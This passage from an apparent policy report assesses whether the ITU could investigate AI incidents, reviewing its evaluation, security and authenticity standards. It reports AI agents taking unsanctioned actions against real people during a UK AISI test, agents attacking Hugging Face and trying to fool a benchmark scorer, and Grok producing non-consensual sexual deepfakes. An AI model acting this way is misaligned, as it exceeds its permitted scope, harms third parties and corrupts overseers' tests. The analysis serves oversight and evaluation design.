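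In July 2026 one of these tests itself became an incident. According to the news site Cyber Daily, AISI had run a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of this behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity, stopped the tests and later published a 35-page technical report.

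The episode shows how hard it is to build a test environment. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the report identified five possible contributing factors, including that AISI had disabled some safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In Anthropic's case, the configuration error contradicted the models' instructions, which described a simulation without internet access. Both organisations specialise in this work, so a new testing team at the ITU would have to expect similar errors.

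Evaluators also need to repeat their tests. The agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs, so a team that tried the challenge five times could easily have seen nothing wrong. A cybersecurity specialist then has to examine the runs and decide which actions were part of the challenge and which were real attacks.

Evaluators also need to compare results with a human baseline. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. A claim like that means little unless evaluators have recruited and paid experts to do the same kind of task and timed their work.

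Biological cases are harder to investigate. In the ricin case, a toxicologist would first have to read the chat log. Since the suspect was a doctor, evaluators would then have to compare doctors who used the model with doctors who had only textbooks and the internet. If both groups did equally well, the model had added little. No responsible evaluator would ask either group to make ricin, so the test would have to rely on written answers or harmless laboratory work, which may be a poor guide to what someone could do in practice.

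### Misuse, and the skills for each type of incident

The ricin case is also an example of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. Testing public products for misuse requires no special access. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that all four applied their safety restrictions at first, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan an attack. OpenAI replied that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements. An assessor therefore has to know which version of a model was in use during an incident.

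A covert test can show that a chatbot would help an attacker, but an investigator needs records from the developer and the police to find out whether it helped a particular suspect, as in the ricin case.

The table below lists the skills needed to investigate three types of incident: a model failure, such as the Hugging Face attack; a newly discovered dangerous capability; and misuse. "With internal records" marks work that depends on the developer's own logs, account details or training data. Testing a closed model without its safeguards also requires the developer's cooperation, even when no records are needed.

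| Skill | Model failure | Dangerous capability | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts or chat logs, and checking AI tools that read them | Needed, with internal records | Needed, for the evaluator's own test runs | Needed, with internal records |
| Checking that the evidence is complete and unaltered | Needed, with internal records | Needed, for the evaluator's own test runs | Needed, with internal records |
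| Tracing behaviour back to training | Needed, with internal records | Not usually | Not usually |
| Computer forensics on a victim's systems | Needed if the model broke into them | Not usually | Needed if the attacker broke into them |
| Building and securing test environments | Needed to reproduce the behaviour | Needed | Needed to test whether safeguards fail |
| Specialist knowledge of the harm, such as cybersecurity or toxicology | Needed | Needed | Needed |
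| Comparing the model with human experts | Not usually | Needed | Needed to judge how much the model helped |
| Identifying the user and working with police | Not usually | Not usually | Needed, with internal records |
| Protecting confidential data | Needed | Needed | Needed |

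## The ITU's standards for testing and securing AI models

ITU members have written standards that touch on some of these skills. Study Group 21, which handles multimedia, has produced Recommendations on evaluating AI models. Study Group 17, which handles security, is drafting others on protecting AI systems and managing incidents. Some of these texts are in force and public, but only ITU members can read the drafts.

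### Two standards for evaluating AI models

The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) consists of two Recommendations. F.748.44 ("Benchmark") has been in force since March 2025 and F.748.77 ("General") since December 2025. Both took the faster approval route. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so the term covers every frontier model and many weaker ones.

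A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models to compare their scores. F.748.44 covers the parts of a benchmark (the capabilities to test, the datasets, the method and the testing tool) and then sets requirements for six abilities or qualities of a model:

- understanding
- generation
- reasoning
- knowledge
- reliability
- robustness.

The datasets include multiple-choice and subjective questions at several levels of difficulty, according to *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, an overview by the ITU's Study Group 21. F.748.44 provides for both automated and manual evaluation. Software can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but a person usually has to judge the answer to a subjective question, such as a request for a summary.

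CADE, a civil society project that follows digital standards, outlines the wider procedure in F.748.77 in *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. Evaluators analyse the purpose of the assessment, prepare the test environment and datasets, test the model and analyse the results, which they may publish. They assess functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and suitability for real uses. This includes how the model copes with errors and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make it fail) and whether it can operate safely in practice. The testing tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and not favour particular models or technologies.

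Other standards in the series apply to particular kinds of model. F.748.74, on models that handle several media, includes metrics such as word error rate and BLEU. Word error rate, used for speech recognition, is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. BLEU, used for translation, measures how many short word sequences in a model's output also appear in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Both metrics need a correct answer prepared in advance. Another text, F.PEM-LLM, covers the speed of AI services, such as how long a user waits for the first word of a reply.

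The ITU says F.748.44 should help companies analyse and improve their models, and help users build and choose products. It could be useful to a hospital comparing two chatbots. But buyers mostly care about typical performance, while incident investigators often care about rare failures. A model that misbehaved as rarely as the agents in UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge could still look fairly dependable in a product comparison.

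An ITU seminar in July 2026 had a similar commercial focus. *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), published by RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, reports that the seminar's themes included monitoring models for declining performance and using AI to automate testing. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that month was not a case of declining performance.

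### Security requirements for AI systems

Study Group 17 has a broader remit for AI than these evaluation standards would suggest. One of its Questions, described in the ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*, covers misuse, unintended behaviour and agents that act on their own. It divides the field into four areas:

- protecting AI systems from attack
- using AI to improve cybersecurity
- countering the misuse of AI, including AI-enabled cyberattacks
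- securing AI in sectors such as healthcare and finance.

The main text so far is X.2211, the ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2026). It sets requirements for an AI system's whole life, from planning and data preparation through design, training and deployment to operation and maintenance. Any organisation involved in those stages could use it.

X.2211 is not yet a Recommendation. In June 2026 the study group "determined" the draft, meaning it judged the text ready for the slower approval route. The ITU has sent it to member states for consultation with 18 other security drafts, and none of the ITU's *Circulars* up to late November reported its approval. The earliest date for a decision is probably the study group's next full meeting, in January 2027. Approval is likely but not automatic. The ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the June meeting records that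 the group approved ten texts by this route but not an eleventh.

The ITU (2026) restricts the text of X.2211 to holders of a TIES account, its login for members, but an early outline is public. Park (2024) presented it at an ITU workshop in *Security requirements for AI systems*, and the draft may have changed a good deal since. The outline matches threats to the stages of a system's life at which they arise. They include poisoned training data, inputs that trick a model, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it many times. The outline also assigns tasks by role. For example, developers have to check open-source software for vulnerabilities, and data scientists have to protect training data from unauthorised access.

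In nearly all of these cases the AI system is the target of an attack. At Hugging Face, AI agents were the attackers, and a company could meet every requirement on poisoned data and still run such agents. Two items in Park's outline come closer to covering this kind of incident. Operators should keep monitoring systems that continue to learn, and they should decide what information to log so they can trace the effects of a system's outputs. Both are recommendations, whereas the checks on open-source software are requirements.

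The study group has begun to work more directly on agents. At its June meeting, it added 71 items to its work programme, including a security framework for autonomous agents and a report on controls over their behaviour. It also added a technical report on how to assess the offensive cyber capabilities of large language models, the subject closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, and agreed a technical report with guidelines for security benchmarks of foundation models. Technical reports inform members but set no requirements, and the work on offensive capabilities had begun only a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

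### Incident guidelines from the ITU and ETSI

The study group's draft on AI incidents is further from completion. X.sim-genAI, the ITU's *Guidelines for security incident management of generative artificial intelligence services* (2025), has a target date of December 2027. It will take the same slower approval route as X.2211, which went to member states for consultation after meeting its target date. If X.sim-genAI does the same, it probably won't be in force before 2028. The ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026) dates from August and is again available only to TIES users.

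The guidelines should help service providers prepare for, detect, respond to and learn from security incidents, and make practice more consistent across organisations. A leak of customers' chat logs would presumably count as a security incident, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot encouraging a user's delusion would.

In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards body based in France and known for its mobile phone standards, published a specification on the same broad subject, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026). It has three parts, and anyone can download Part 1, which sets up a system for finding and sharing information about AI incidents. Part 2 contains a general format for incident reports, based on the OECD's work, and Part 3 contains a format for security.

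In Part 1, ETSI defines an incident as requiring harm, as the OECD does, but it also defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which covers most near misses. An organisation could therefore record the Hugging Face intrusion without first settling how much harm it had caused. ETSI separately defines serious incidents, serious hazards and AI disasters, the last of which may overwhelm a community's capacity to cope.

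The basic record in Part 1 has only five required fields: the version of the format, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Two optional fields cover access restrictions and other useful information. Each record points to a source of information about incidents, such as a database. Any organisation can run its own copy of the catalogue of these records and synchronise it with others. ETSI borrowed this design from a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities, so no central office decides which reports are correct. Some details were unfinished in March, including the address of ETSI's own repository.

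ETSI also found that people working on AI safety and people working on AI security need different information about incidents. It identified three groups of users: independent collectors of reports, governments that run national databases, and companies that deal with vulnerabilities in their products. The ITU's draft appears to serve mainly these companies, since it advises service providers on their own response.

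For an international alert desk, ETSI's approach is more immediately useful, because the desk would need to combine reports from many countries. The ITU could adopt or refer to ETSI's formats instead of designing its own. It seems to have little competing work, as in June 2026 Study Group 17 discontinued two items on structured formats for exchanging information about cyber threats. But a common format would only pass on other people's findings, including any false claim by a developer that its agents had been under control throughout.

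### The standards applied to the Hugging Face attack

The table below lists what each provision might have produced if OpenAI or an outside assessor had applied it to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The X.2211 entry is based on Park's early outline, and the X.sim-genAI entry is based on the draft's stated purpose.

| Provision | What it would have produced | Finding about the agents' conduct? |
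|---|---|---|
| F.748.44: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge | Scores on test questions | No |
| F.748.44: reliability and robustness | Scores for how dependably the model performs | No |
| F.748.44: automated and manual evaluation | Grades for the model's answers | No, unless a human grader happened to notice something odd |
| F.748.77: preparing the test environment and datasets | A chance to check the agents' isolation and the tasks before the test | No, but it might have helped to prevent the attack |
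| F.748.77: assessing security | Evidence on resistance to hostile inputs and on safe operation | Possibly, if evaluators had tested agents with tools and a network |
| F.748.77: analysing results | An explanation of the scores | Only if the analysts had also read the transcripts |
| X.2211: deciding what to log | Records of what the system did | No, but investigators could have used the records |
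| X.sim-genAI: detecting, responding and learning | The company's own review of the incident | Possibly, though the finding would be the company's own |
| ETSI: definitions and report formats | A classified report that other organisations could read | No |

An assessor would not have learned from any of the provisions alone what Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts, such as the agents' attempts to fool the benchmark's scorer.

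The attack also violated an assumption behind ordinary benchmarks, that a model answers the questions without tampering with the test. Consistent tools would not have solved that problem, because a scorer that an agent has fooled can give the same wrong result every time. Disclosing metrics helps people compare models, but an agent that can read the metrics also learns what to fake. A future standard for testing agents would have to treat the agent as a possible threat to the test.

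A standard could do more for prevention. Impossible tasks tended to push the agents towards cheating, so it could include steps for evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable and to test the isolation before a run begins. Both checks would fit into the preparation stage that F.748.77 already has.

One ITU Recommendation, F.748.46 of March 2025, matches the case better. It covers requirements and evaluation methods for AI agents built on large pre-trained models, and is listed in AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)*. But using an evaluation method requires running the model, and the outside investigators could not run the main model.

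X.sim-genAI might not apply, because it concerns generative AI services and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that no customer was using. The study group still has a year in which it could widen the draft to cover incidents during development and testing.

The ITU could also add a rule on preserving evidence, which would help any later investigator. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate after a serious incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. ETSI's security standard for AI requires operators to log system and user actions to support investigations. An ITU guideline with similar wording could reach countries that have no such rules, although companies could ignore it unless a government made it binding.

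### What the ITU could contribute

These texts support a reasonable case for giving the ITU some part in judging incidents. One argument is that countries need a shared vocabulary for tests. If two governments test the same model after an incident and only one calls it unsafe, their officials can't work out why they disagree unless they know which version each tested, in what environment, on which tasks and by what measure. The workflow in F.748.77 is a template for reporting most of this. A country with no AI security institute would gain the most from a procedure that other countries had already agreed on.

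The ITU also has real experience in security. Its Study Group 17 maintains X.509, the standard for the digital certificates that let a browser check a website's identity. The group's June meeting drew 410 participants from 54 countries and approved texts including X.2105, which deals with threats to the software supply chain, in which an attacker tampers with code that other people will later use. The malicious change that an agent submitted to a Hugging Face code repository was something of this kind. People who work on such threats could help describe what the agents did to the victim, even if they had never read an agent's transcript.

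ETSI's specification relies on an ITU Recommendation, X.1500, to describe how organisations exchange cybersecurity information. X.1500 divides the work into five activities: structuring the information, finding the right sources and contacts, agreeing on trust and policy, making and answering requests, and protecting the integrity of the exchange. An ITU incident desk would have to do all five, and the ITU's members agreed on how to describe them before frontier AI existed.

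The study groups can also work fairly fast on technical subjects. F.748.44 went from registration to approval in nine months. A short Recommendation on documenting tests of AI agents might take about as long if no member state objected.

### Writing a test and running one

However, writing a test method is different from running it on a dangerous model. The UK AISI challenge of July 2026 shows how much a written method can help and how much still depends on the people running the test.

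A standard could have set the number of runs, for instance. Agents misbehaved in about 8.2% of AISI's runs. If every run carried that same risk independently, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs would be (1 − 0.082)^*n*. For five runs this is about 65%, and a team would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any. This is a simplification, because AISI tested several models and most of the misbehaviour came from one. Still, a committee could agree on a minimum number of runs for a given failure rate, and ITU delegates are capable of writing that into a standard.

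The rest of the work depended on AISI's access to the models and on its staff, who had to build the test environment and distinguish real attacks from legitimate steps in the challenge. The ITU could issue a Recommendation that evaluators report every action outside the scope of a test, but they would still have to recognise such actions in a long transcript.

Some tests for dangerous capabilities are also hard to standardise in public. ITU Recommendations are open documents, which helps buyers compare products. But developers may train models on a published benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores a poor measure of ability. A good set of questions about biological weapons could also help an attacker. An ITU standard could describe the form of such a test while a trusted institute kept the questions secret, but then the institute, not the ITU, would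 hold the knowledge needed to run it.

Study Group 17 registered the work item that became X.2211 in September 2023 and did not have a text ready for consultation until June 2026. A standard on dangerous behaviour by agents could well go through the same slow process, because governments would see regulatory consequences in it. Delegates would also have to agree on thresholds that experts have not settled.

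The ITU wrote X.509, the standard for digital certificates, but it doesn't issue the certificates that websites use or investigate the companies that issue them when something goes wrong. The same arrangement would be natural for AI, with the ITU agreeing on test methods and other organisations applying them. If a model's weights were stolen, a government that wanted to know within days what the thief could do would have to ask an organisation that already had the tests, the computers and a way to run the model.

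## Multimedia authenticity and the ITU's focus groups

Besides its study groups, the ITU gets technical knowledge about AI from looser groups of specialists that outsiders can join. One of these groups works on deepfakes and other synthetic media. That work is fairly close to incident investigation, because both involve examining evidence and working out where it came from.

### Who runs the authenticity work

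The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) grew out of a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking that the ITU held on 31 May 2024. The ITU convened AMAS under the World Standards Cooperation, its partnership with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* divide the work into three pillars: mapping existing standards and looking for gaps (technical), publicising the results (communication), and discussing them with governments (policy).

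Six organisations manage AMAS: the ITU, ISO, IEC, the committee behind the JPEG image format, the Internet Engineering Task Force (which writes internet standards), and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publishes a format for recording where media came from. They elect the chair and at least three vice-chairs for two-year terms. Other participants include a Chinese state research institute, the companies DataTrails and Deep Media, and the human rights organisation Witness. AMAS works by consensus, and its terms of reference don't include testing AI systems, examining disputed images or receiving incident reports.

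Most of the collaboration's leaders come from outside the ITU. In mid-2025, according to the ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, the chair was Alessandra Sala, who directs AI and data science at the stock-image company Shutterstock. Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor in Lausanne who heads the JPEG committee, and an architect from Adobe led the technical pillar. Officials of the IEC and ISO led the other two pillars. The ITU provided the secretariat through one programme coordinator, Vijay Mauree, who was also responsible for digital finance, digital wallets and a focus group on the cost of data services. The terms of reference required the ITU to provide the secretariat only for the first year, after which the task rotates among the three partners.

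An ITU official who needed an opinion on a suspicious video could probably find a good specialist through AMAS, but no participant has agreed to be on call for emergencies.

### The papers of 2025 and 2026

AMAS published two papers in 2025. The technical paper is a guide to existing standards, and the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* reproduces it with a translation. It has 34 entries, from the C2PA format to the files that websites use to turn away web crawlers. The entries fall into five categories:

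- content provenance, meaning the origin and history of a piece of media
- trust and authenticity
- asset identifiers, which are unique codes for pieces of content
- rights declarations, including ways to opt out of AI training
- watermarking.

The secretariats of the IEC, ISO and ITU prepared the paper, so ITU staff were directly involved. In a disclaimer, the secretariats state that the paper has not gone through their organisations' formal approval processes and that readers should not treat it as an official standard.

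The paper is useful as a directory, but it contains no measurements of how well any of the techniques work. Most entries give a publisher, a status and a summary of a few sentences. Eight of the summaries, including those on watermarking and medical images, end with the same sentence about making content easy to identify and retrieve. An investigator could use the paper to find out which standard a file follows, but would need other sources to judge how far to trust the result.

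Five of the 34 entries are ITU or joint texts. Only one, a 2018 framework for trusted media services, was fully published when the paper came out. The other four were drafts. H.MMAUTH covers digital signatures for video, H.VADS sets criteria for assessing services that detect inauthentic video, a third draft extends a video-coding standard, and a fourth gives guidelines for watermarking. In June 2026 Study Group 17 failed to approve the watermarking guidelines, by then numbered X.2210, and the ITU gave no reason in its summary of the meeting. The group did add a work item on a method for evaluating security related to deepfakes.

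In 2024 the ITU planned for the technical pillar to map standards for deepfake detection, watermarking and authenticity. The 2025 paper has no separate category for detection, and only one entry, H.VADS, is devoted to it. This may reflect a shortage of standards, but detection is the technique investigators need most when a file carries no record of its origin.

The second 2025 paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025), gives policymakers and regulators a matrix for deciding what to regulate, whether to make the rules mandatory, and how much effort to put in. It also includes checklists for designing regulations, developing technology and preparing for a crisis. A crisis checklist could help a government respond to a wave of deepfakes, but it would not explain why an AI system had produced them.

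In 2026 AMAS also published an updated version of the technical paper and a survey of how governments in different regions are responding to synthetic media in law, and where their approaches are converging. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala says the group now concentrates on policy alignment between regions, interoperable technical standards, and a student research programme. She doesn't think detection tools or regulation can solve the problem alone, and wants governments to make media literacy part of their laws on deepfakes.

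### What provenance, watermarks and detectors can prove

A provenance record accompanies a file and lists facts such as who created the file, when, and what changes they made. To make the record hard to fake, the software that creates it usually computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. H.MMAUTH uses the same principle for video, and a trusted third party supplies the public key.

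A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed this content and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. A photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene, and a thief who steals the key can sign anything. A missing signature proves very little, because most pictures have never had one and screenshots normally don't preserve it.

A watermark is a signal inside the content itself, so it can survive some copying that would strip out a provenance record. An image generator can adjust pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but the developer's software can find. If the pattern is there, the image probably came from that generator, unless someone has forged the mark. If it isn't, the image may have come from a generator that adds no watermark, or cropping, compression or editing may have removed the signal. The technical paper lists a draft standard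 from the engineering body IEEE for testing how much of this damage a watermark can withstand.

Deepfake detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the content. Developers typically train them on many real and synthetic examples, and the detector then scores how closely a new file resembles the synthetic ones. The score is a statistical estimate, and it tends to be less reliable when the file has been compressed or comes from a generator whose output was not in the training data.

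The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on how common fakes are among the files it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 95% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 100 out of 10,000 images are synthetic, it will flag 95 of those and 495 real ones, so only about 16% of the flagged images will be fake. If half the images are synthetic, 95% of the flagged ones will be fake. An investigator who reports a detector's score without this context could badly mislead a government.

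People with AMAS experience should understand these limits. The 2025 workshop aimed to discuss how effective watermarking, provenance and detection are and what gaps remain, according to the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. A country could use this expertise if, say, a video appeared to show a head of state announcing a war. The urgent question would be whether the video was genuine, and specialists in authenticity are the right people to ask.

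### The sexual deepfakes made with Grok

The mass production of sexual deepfakes on the social network X is a harder test. At the peak, users generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) credit this figure to the research group AI Forensics in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the companion to their paper on escalation criteria.

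This is nearly two images a second. At one minute per image, a specialist would need about 112 hours to check an hour's output. Investigators would therefore have to work from samples, which is feasible because a random sample of about 1,070 images is enough to estimate what share of the output is sexual to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. The sampling requires basic statistics and people who are willing to look at the pictures.

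The table below lists what an assessor would want to know and whether AMAS's knowledge would help.

| Question | Evidence | Would AMAS's knowledge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image synthetic? | The file, and ideally the original photograph | Usually, with some risk of error |
| Did Grok make it? | A provenance record, a watermark, a post on X or xAI's logs | Yes, if a record or watermark survives |
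| Did the person shown consent? | That person's own account | No |
| How many images were there? | A random sample of Grok's output | Only in part, since people must judge the content |
| Why did Grok comply with the requests? | xAI's filters, instructions, training and internal decisions | No |
| How severe was the harm overall? | The number and ages of victims, and medical and legal evidence | No |

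The first two answers could be very useful to a victim, who might need to show an employer or a court that a picture is fake, or prove that it came from Grok after strangers had copied it to other sites. But they would not have helped much with the decision to escalate. If Grok had posted an image from its own account on X, for example, the origin would be obvious without forensic work.

The harm also doesn't depend on deception. Buttle and Parokkil distinguish misinformation, which is false but not meant to cause harm, from disinformation, which is false and meant to mislead, harm or manipulate. Their third category, malinformation, is factual information used out of context to cause harm, such as non-consensual intimate imagery. A sexual deepfake doesn't fit that category well because the picture is fabricated, and it can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.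 Even a perfect provenance label, which would tell viewers that Grok had made the picture, would not undo that harm.

To find out why the safeguards failed, an assessor would need to know what xAI had intended Grok to refuse. The company may have had no filter for such requests, users may have found wording that got past one, or someone at xAI may have decided to allow more than its competitors did. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but the images would look much the same in all three cases. The evidence would be in xAI's logs and internal messages. Investigators need such records for most kinds of misuse, and AMAS has no right to see them.

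Even the people who designed the escalation criteria found it difficult to rate the severity of the harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate level 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, while the pattern across millions of images reaches level 4 or 5. Yet when they applied the scale's written descriptions, the case scored level 3 in several categories and did not reach level 4 in any. The scale describes loss of dignity as poorly as psychological harm, and has no rule for adding up moderate harm of several kinds.

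They escalated the case anyway, because under their criteria linked incidents count as one. They borrowed this rule from European financial regulation, which requires banks to combine related computer failures. Their decision seems right, but the scale alone did not settle it. They had to use their own judgement, and regulators had already treated the harm as severe. An ITU panel of image specialists would have had no better basis for the rating, and might well have focused on whether the pictures were properly labelled.

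### The health group's audits

The ITU has had more direct experience of testing AI models in medicine. From 2018 to 2023, it and the WHO ran a focus group on AI for health, which aimed to develop standard ways of evaluating AI systems for diagnosis, triage and treatment. Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin chaired the group. Doctors and engineers formed smaller topic groups on particular tasks, such as recognising skin disease or detecting tuberculosis.

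Some participants went on to audit models. In *ML4H Auditing*, Luis Oala and colleagues (2020) applied the group's framework to three models, one for detecting diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), one for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and one for classifying blood cells to help diagnose leukaemia. They assessed bias, whether they could interpret the results, and robustness to changes in input. They concluded that auditors have to adapt a general framework to each case and should assess quality throughout a model's development.

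This went further than publishing a checklist and suggests that an ITU group can attract people who know how to test AI. But Oala and his colleagues worked mainly at research institutes and companies, and the ITU provided the forum.

The models were also much easier to test than a frontier model. Each had a narrow task, and doctors could supply the correct answer for each eye scan or blood cell. None of the three could use tools, reach the internet or interfere with the test. The health group's experience would help most if a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, and the WHO's clinicians could help define severe psychological harm. The group's experience would have been little help in explaining what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

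### Trust and identity for AI agents

A newer group deals directly with AI agents. On 9 July 2026 the ITU (2026) announced the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which reports to Study Group 17. According to the ITU, anyone from a member country can join free of charge. Its co-chairs are Debora Comparin of the French defence and security company Thales and Amir Banifatemi.

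The group starts from the problem that existing identity systems are designed for people and fixed pieces of software. An agent may act for a person, pass part of the task to another agent, and log in to several companies' services along the way. Each company needs to know which agent it is dealing with, who authorised it, and whether it is behaving as it should. Advanced Television's *ITU launches initiative to build trust in AI behaviour* (2026) lists six planned outputs:

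- common terms and definitions
- reference architectures for identity and trust, and for how agents find each other
- frameworks for establishing, checking and withdrawing trust
- ways to make digital identities and credentials work across systems
- security criteria and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of agents
- a roadmap for future standards.

The ITU also attached examples of more specific work to the group's terms of reference. Members could study how to recognise unusual behaviour by comparing an agent's actions with a normal baseline, and how to infer its intentions from a sequence of actions. They could define when a human must step in, which problems to escalate and what records to keep for an audit. Other suggestions include looking for security gaps in open-source agents and adapting the X.509 certificate standard to agents. Members still have to propose these projects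 and carry them out.

Some of this could have helped at Hugging Face. If the agents had carried credentials that identified their operator, and Hugging Face had kept a record of them, OpenAI might have realised much sooner that its own models were responsible. A sudden burst of unusual requests could also have triggered an alarm.

But credentials mainly help identify agents that request access in the normal way. An agent that breaks in can use a stolen password or no identity at all, and a company can then identify it only from other traces. Inferring the agents' intentions from their actions would also have been unreliable. Investigators recognised the agents' interest in the scorer from their written reasoning, which a Hugging Face engineer watching their requests could not have seen.

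The ITU has also excluded AI governance, agent protocols and national digital identity systems from the group's scope. Members can therefore propose escalation criteria as part of a technical design, but the group is not well suited to deciding which governments should act on an incident or whether a developer was at fault.

According to Advanced Television, the group planned to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva two months later, around the time of Study Group 17's next plenary. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of the Paris meeting. Any recommendations are unlikely to come soon. The Next Web (2026) calls focus groups a slow instrument and expects companies to set their own standards before this one finishes. That seems likely for logins and payments, where companies are already competing. Companies have less commercial reason to agree on behavioural warning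 signs, so the ITU may have more room to set standards there.

### What remains when a group ends

When a focus group closes, it hands its documents to its parent study group. The participants go back to their employers, and the ITU has no further right to their time. The health group's documents remain available, and the ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization started a Global Initiative on AI for Health in 2023 to continue the work. This kept the partnership going, but the auditors did not become ITU staff. AMAS could end more easily, because its managing organisations can close it by consensus.

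Study Group 17 offers more continuity. In April 2026 it created a permanent Question on the security of AI, according to the ITU's *Update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). Of the 71 work items it added in June, 18 went to this Question, more than to any other. People from the focus group on agents could continue there as delegates if their employers are members and willing to pay for their time. The focus group will also explore whether to become a lasting collaboration platform, like the ITU's platform on communication standards for intelligent transport. Either route would keep specialists in contact with the ITU for years, although they would still be volunteers with other jobs.

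ITU staff do practical testing in at least one area. Mauree, the AMAS coordinator, leads the ITU's Digital Financial Services Security Lab, which audits the security of mobile payment apps used in emerging economies. He previously coordinated the ITU's work in focus groups on digital finance and digital currency, and led the security group in a Gates Foundation-supported joint programme with the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements.

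Judging from the lab, the ITU can retain expertise when a staff member keeps working on the subject and has a regular task. Payment apps suit this because testers can install them on a phone and run many of the same checks on each. To test a frontier model, the ITU would first have to persuade the developer to give its testers access.

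## Whether the ITU could hire the experts it lacks

The ITU's own staff audit payment apps, but most of the people who write its AI standards work for other employers. Its long list of AI publications is therefore a poor guide to what its staff could investigate.

### Who writes the AI texts

The secretariat has staff who know about AI. In 2025 an internal review mapped more than 100 AI activities across the organisation and counted over 40 staff members whom the ITU calls active "AI curators". They help to run AI for Good, a platform that includes an annual summit, start-up competitions and training courses. This work requires a broad knowledge of the field but not the ability to read an agent's transcript.

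The standards themselves come from members' delegates. One example is X.sim-genAI, a draft guideline on security incidents in generative AI services. When Study Group 17 registered it in December 2025, its supporters were the state-owned operators China Unicom and China Mobile, the technology company Alibaba, its financial affiliate Ant Group, and Soonchunhyang University in South Korea. The ITU lists five editors, including Heung Youl Youm, a Soonchunhyang professor who used to chair Study Group 17. The latest public entry, the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), names Soonchunhyang as a source, along with three organizations that were not among the original supporters: China's industry ministry, the state-owned China Information Communication Technologies Group, and the phone maker Vivo.

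These organisations have relevant skills. Mobile operators routinely deal with security incidents, and Alibaba develops Qwen, one of the best-known Chinese families of AI models, so at least one large AI developer has backed an ITU text on incidents. But this is a single draft, and other groups have different leaders, such as the Thales executive who co-chairs the focus group on agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026, are in neither list and do not appear to contribute to the ITU's AI standards. Microsoft has taken part in the ITU's technical work for many years, notably on video coding. A likely reason OpenAI and Anthropic stay away is that a company can sell a chatbot without any ITU Recommendation, whereas a phone maker needs its equipment to follow common standards. Cost is a less likely reason, since a company can join the standards sector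 for 31,800 Swiss francs (CHF) a year.

### Why delegates would make poor judges

Delegates speak for the government or company that sent them. This does limited harm when they draft a guideline, because every member can read the draft and object to a clause that favours its author. But a finding about an incident would rest on evidence most members could not see, so they would have to trust whoever examined it.

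Suppose Study Group 17 had asked the drafters of X.sim-genAI to find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese ministry official and engineers from Alibaba, a competitor, would have had to ask an American company for its internal records. OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to refuse, and the US government would probably have dismissed a critical finding, even if the work was careful. OpenAI could instead join the ITU and send its own specialists, but they would have the most to lose from an honest answer.

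The ITU already has rules for keeping such interests out of its decisions. Its Constitution forbids staff to take instructions from any government or other outside authority. Members of the Radio Regulations Board serve as custodians of an international public trust rather than as representatives of their countries, and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's administration.

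A board for AI incidents could copy these rules, but it would also need one about financial ties to AI companies. Many AI specialists hold shares in a developer they used to work for, and the board's findings could change the value of those shares. If the ITU excluded everyone with such holdings, it would lose some of the people who know frontier models best. It could ask them to sell their shares, as some governments ask senior officials to do, but that would make the job harder to fill.

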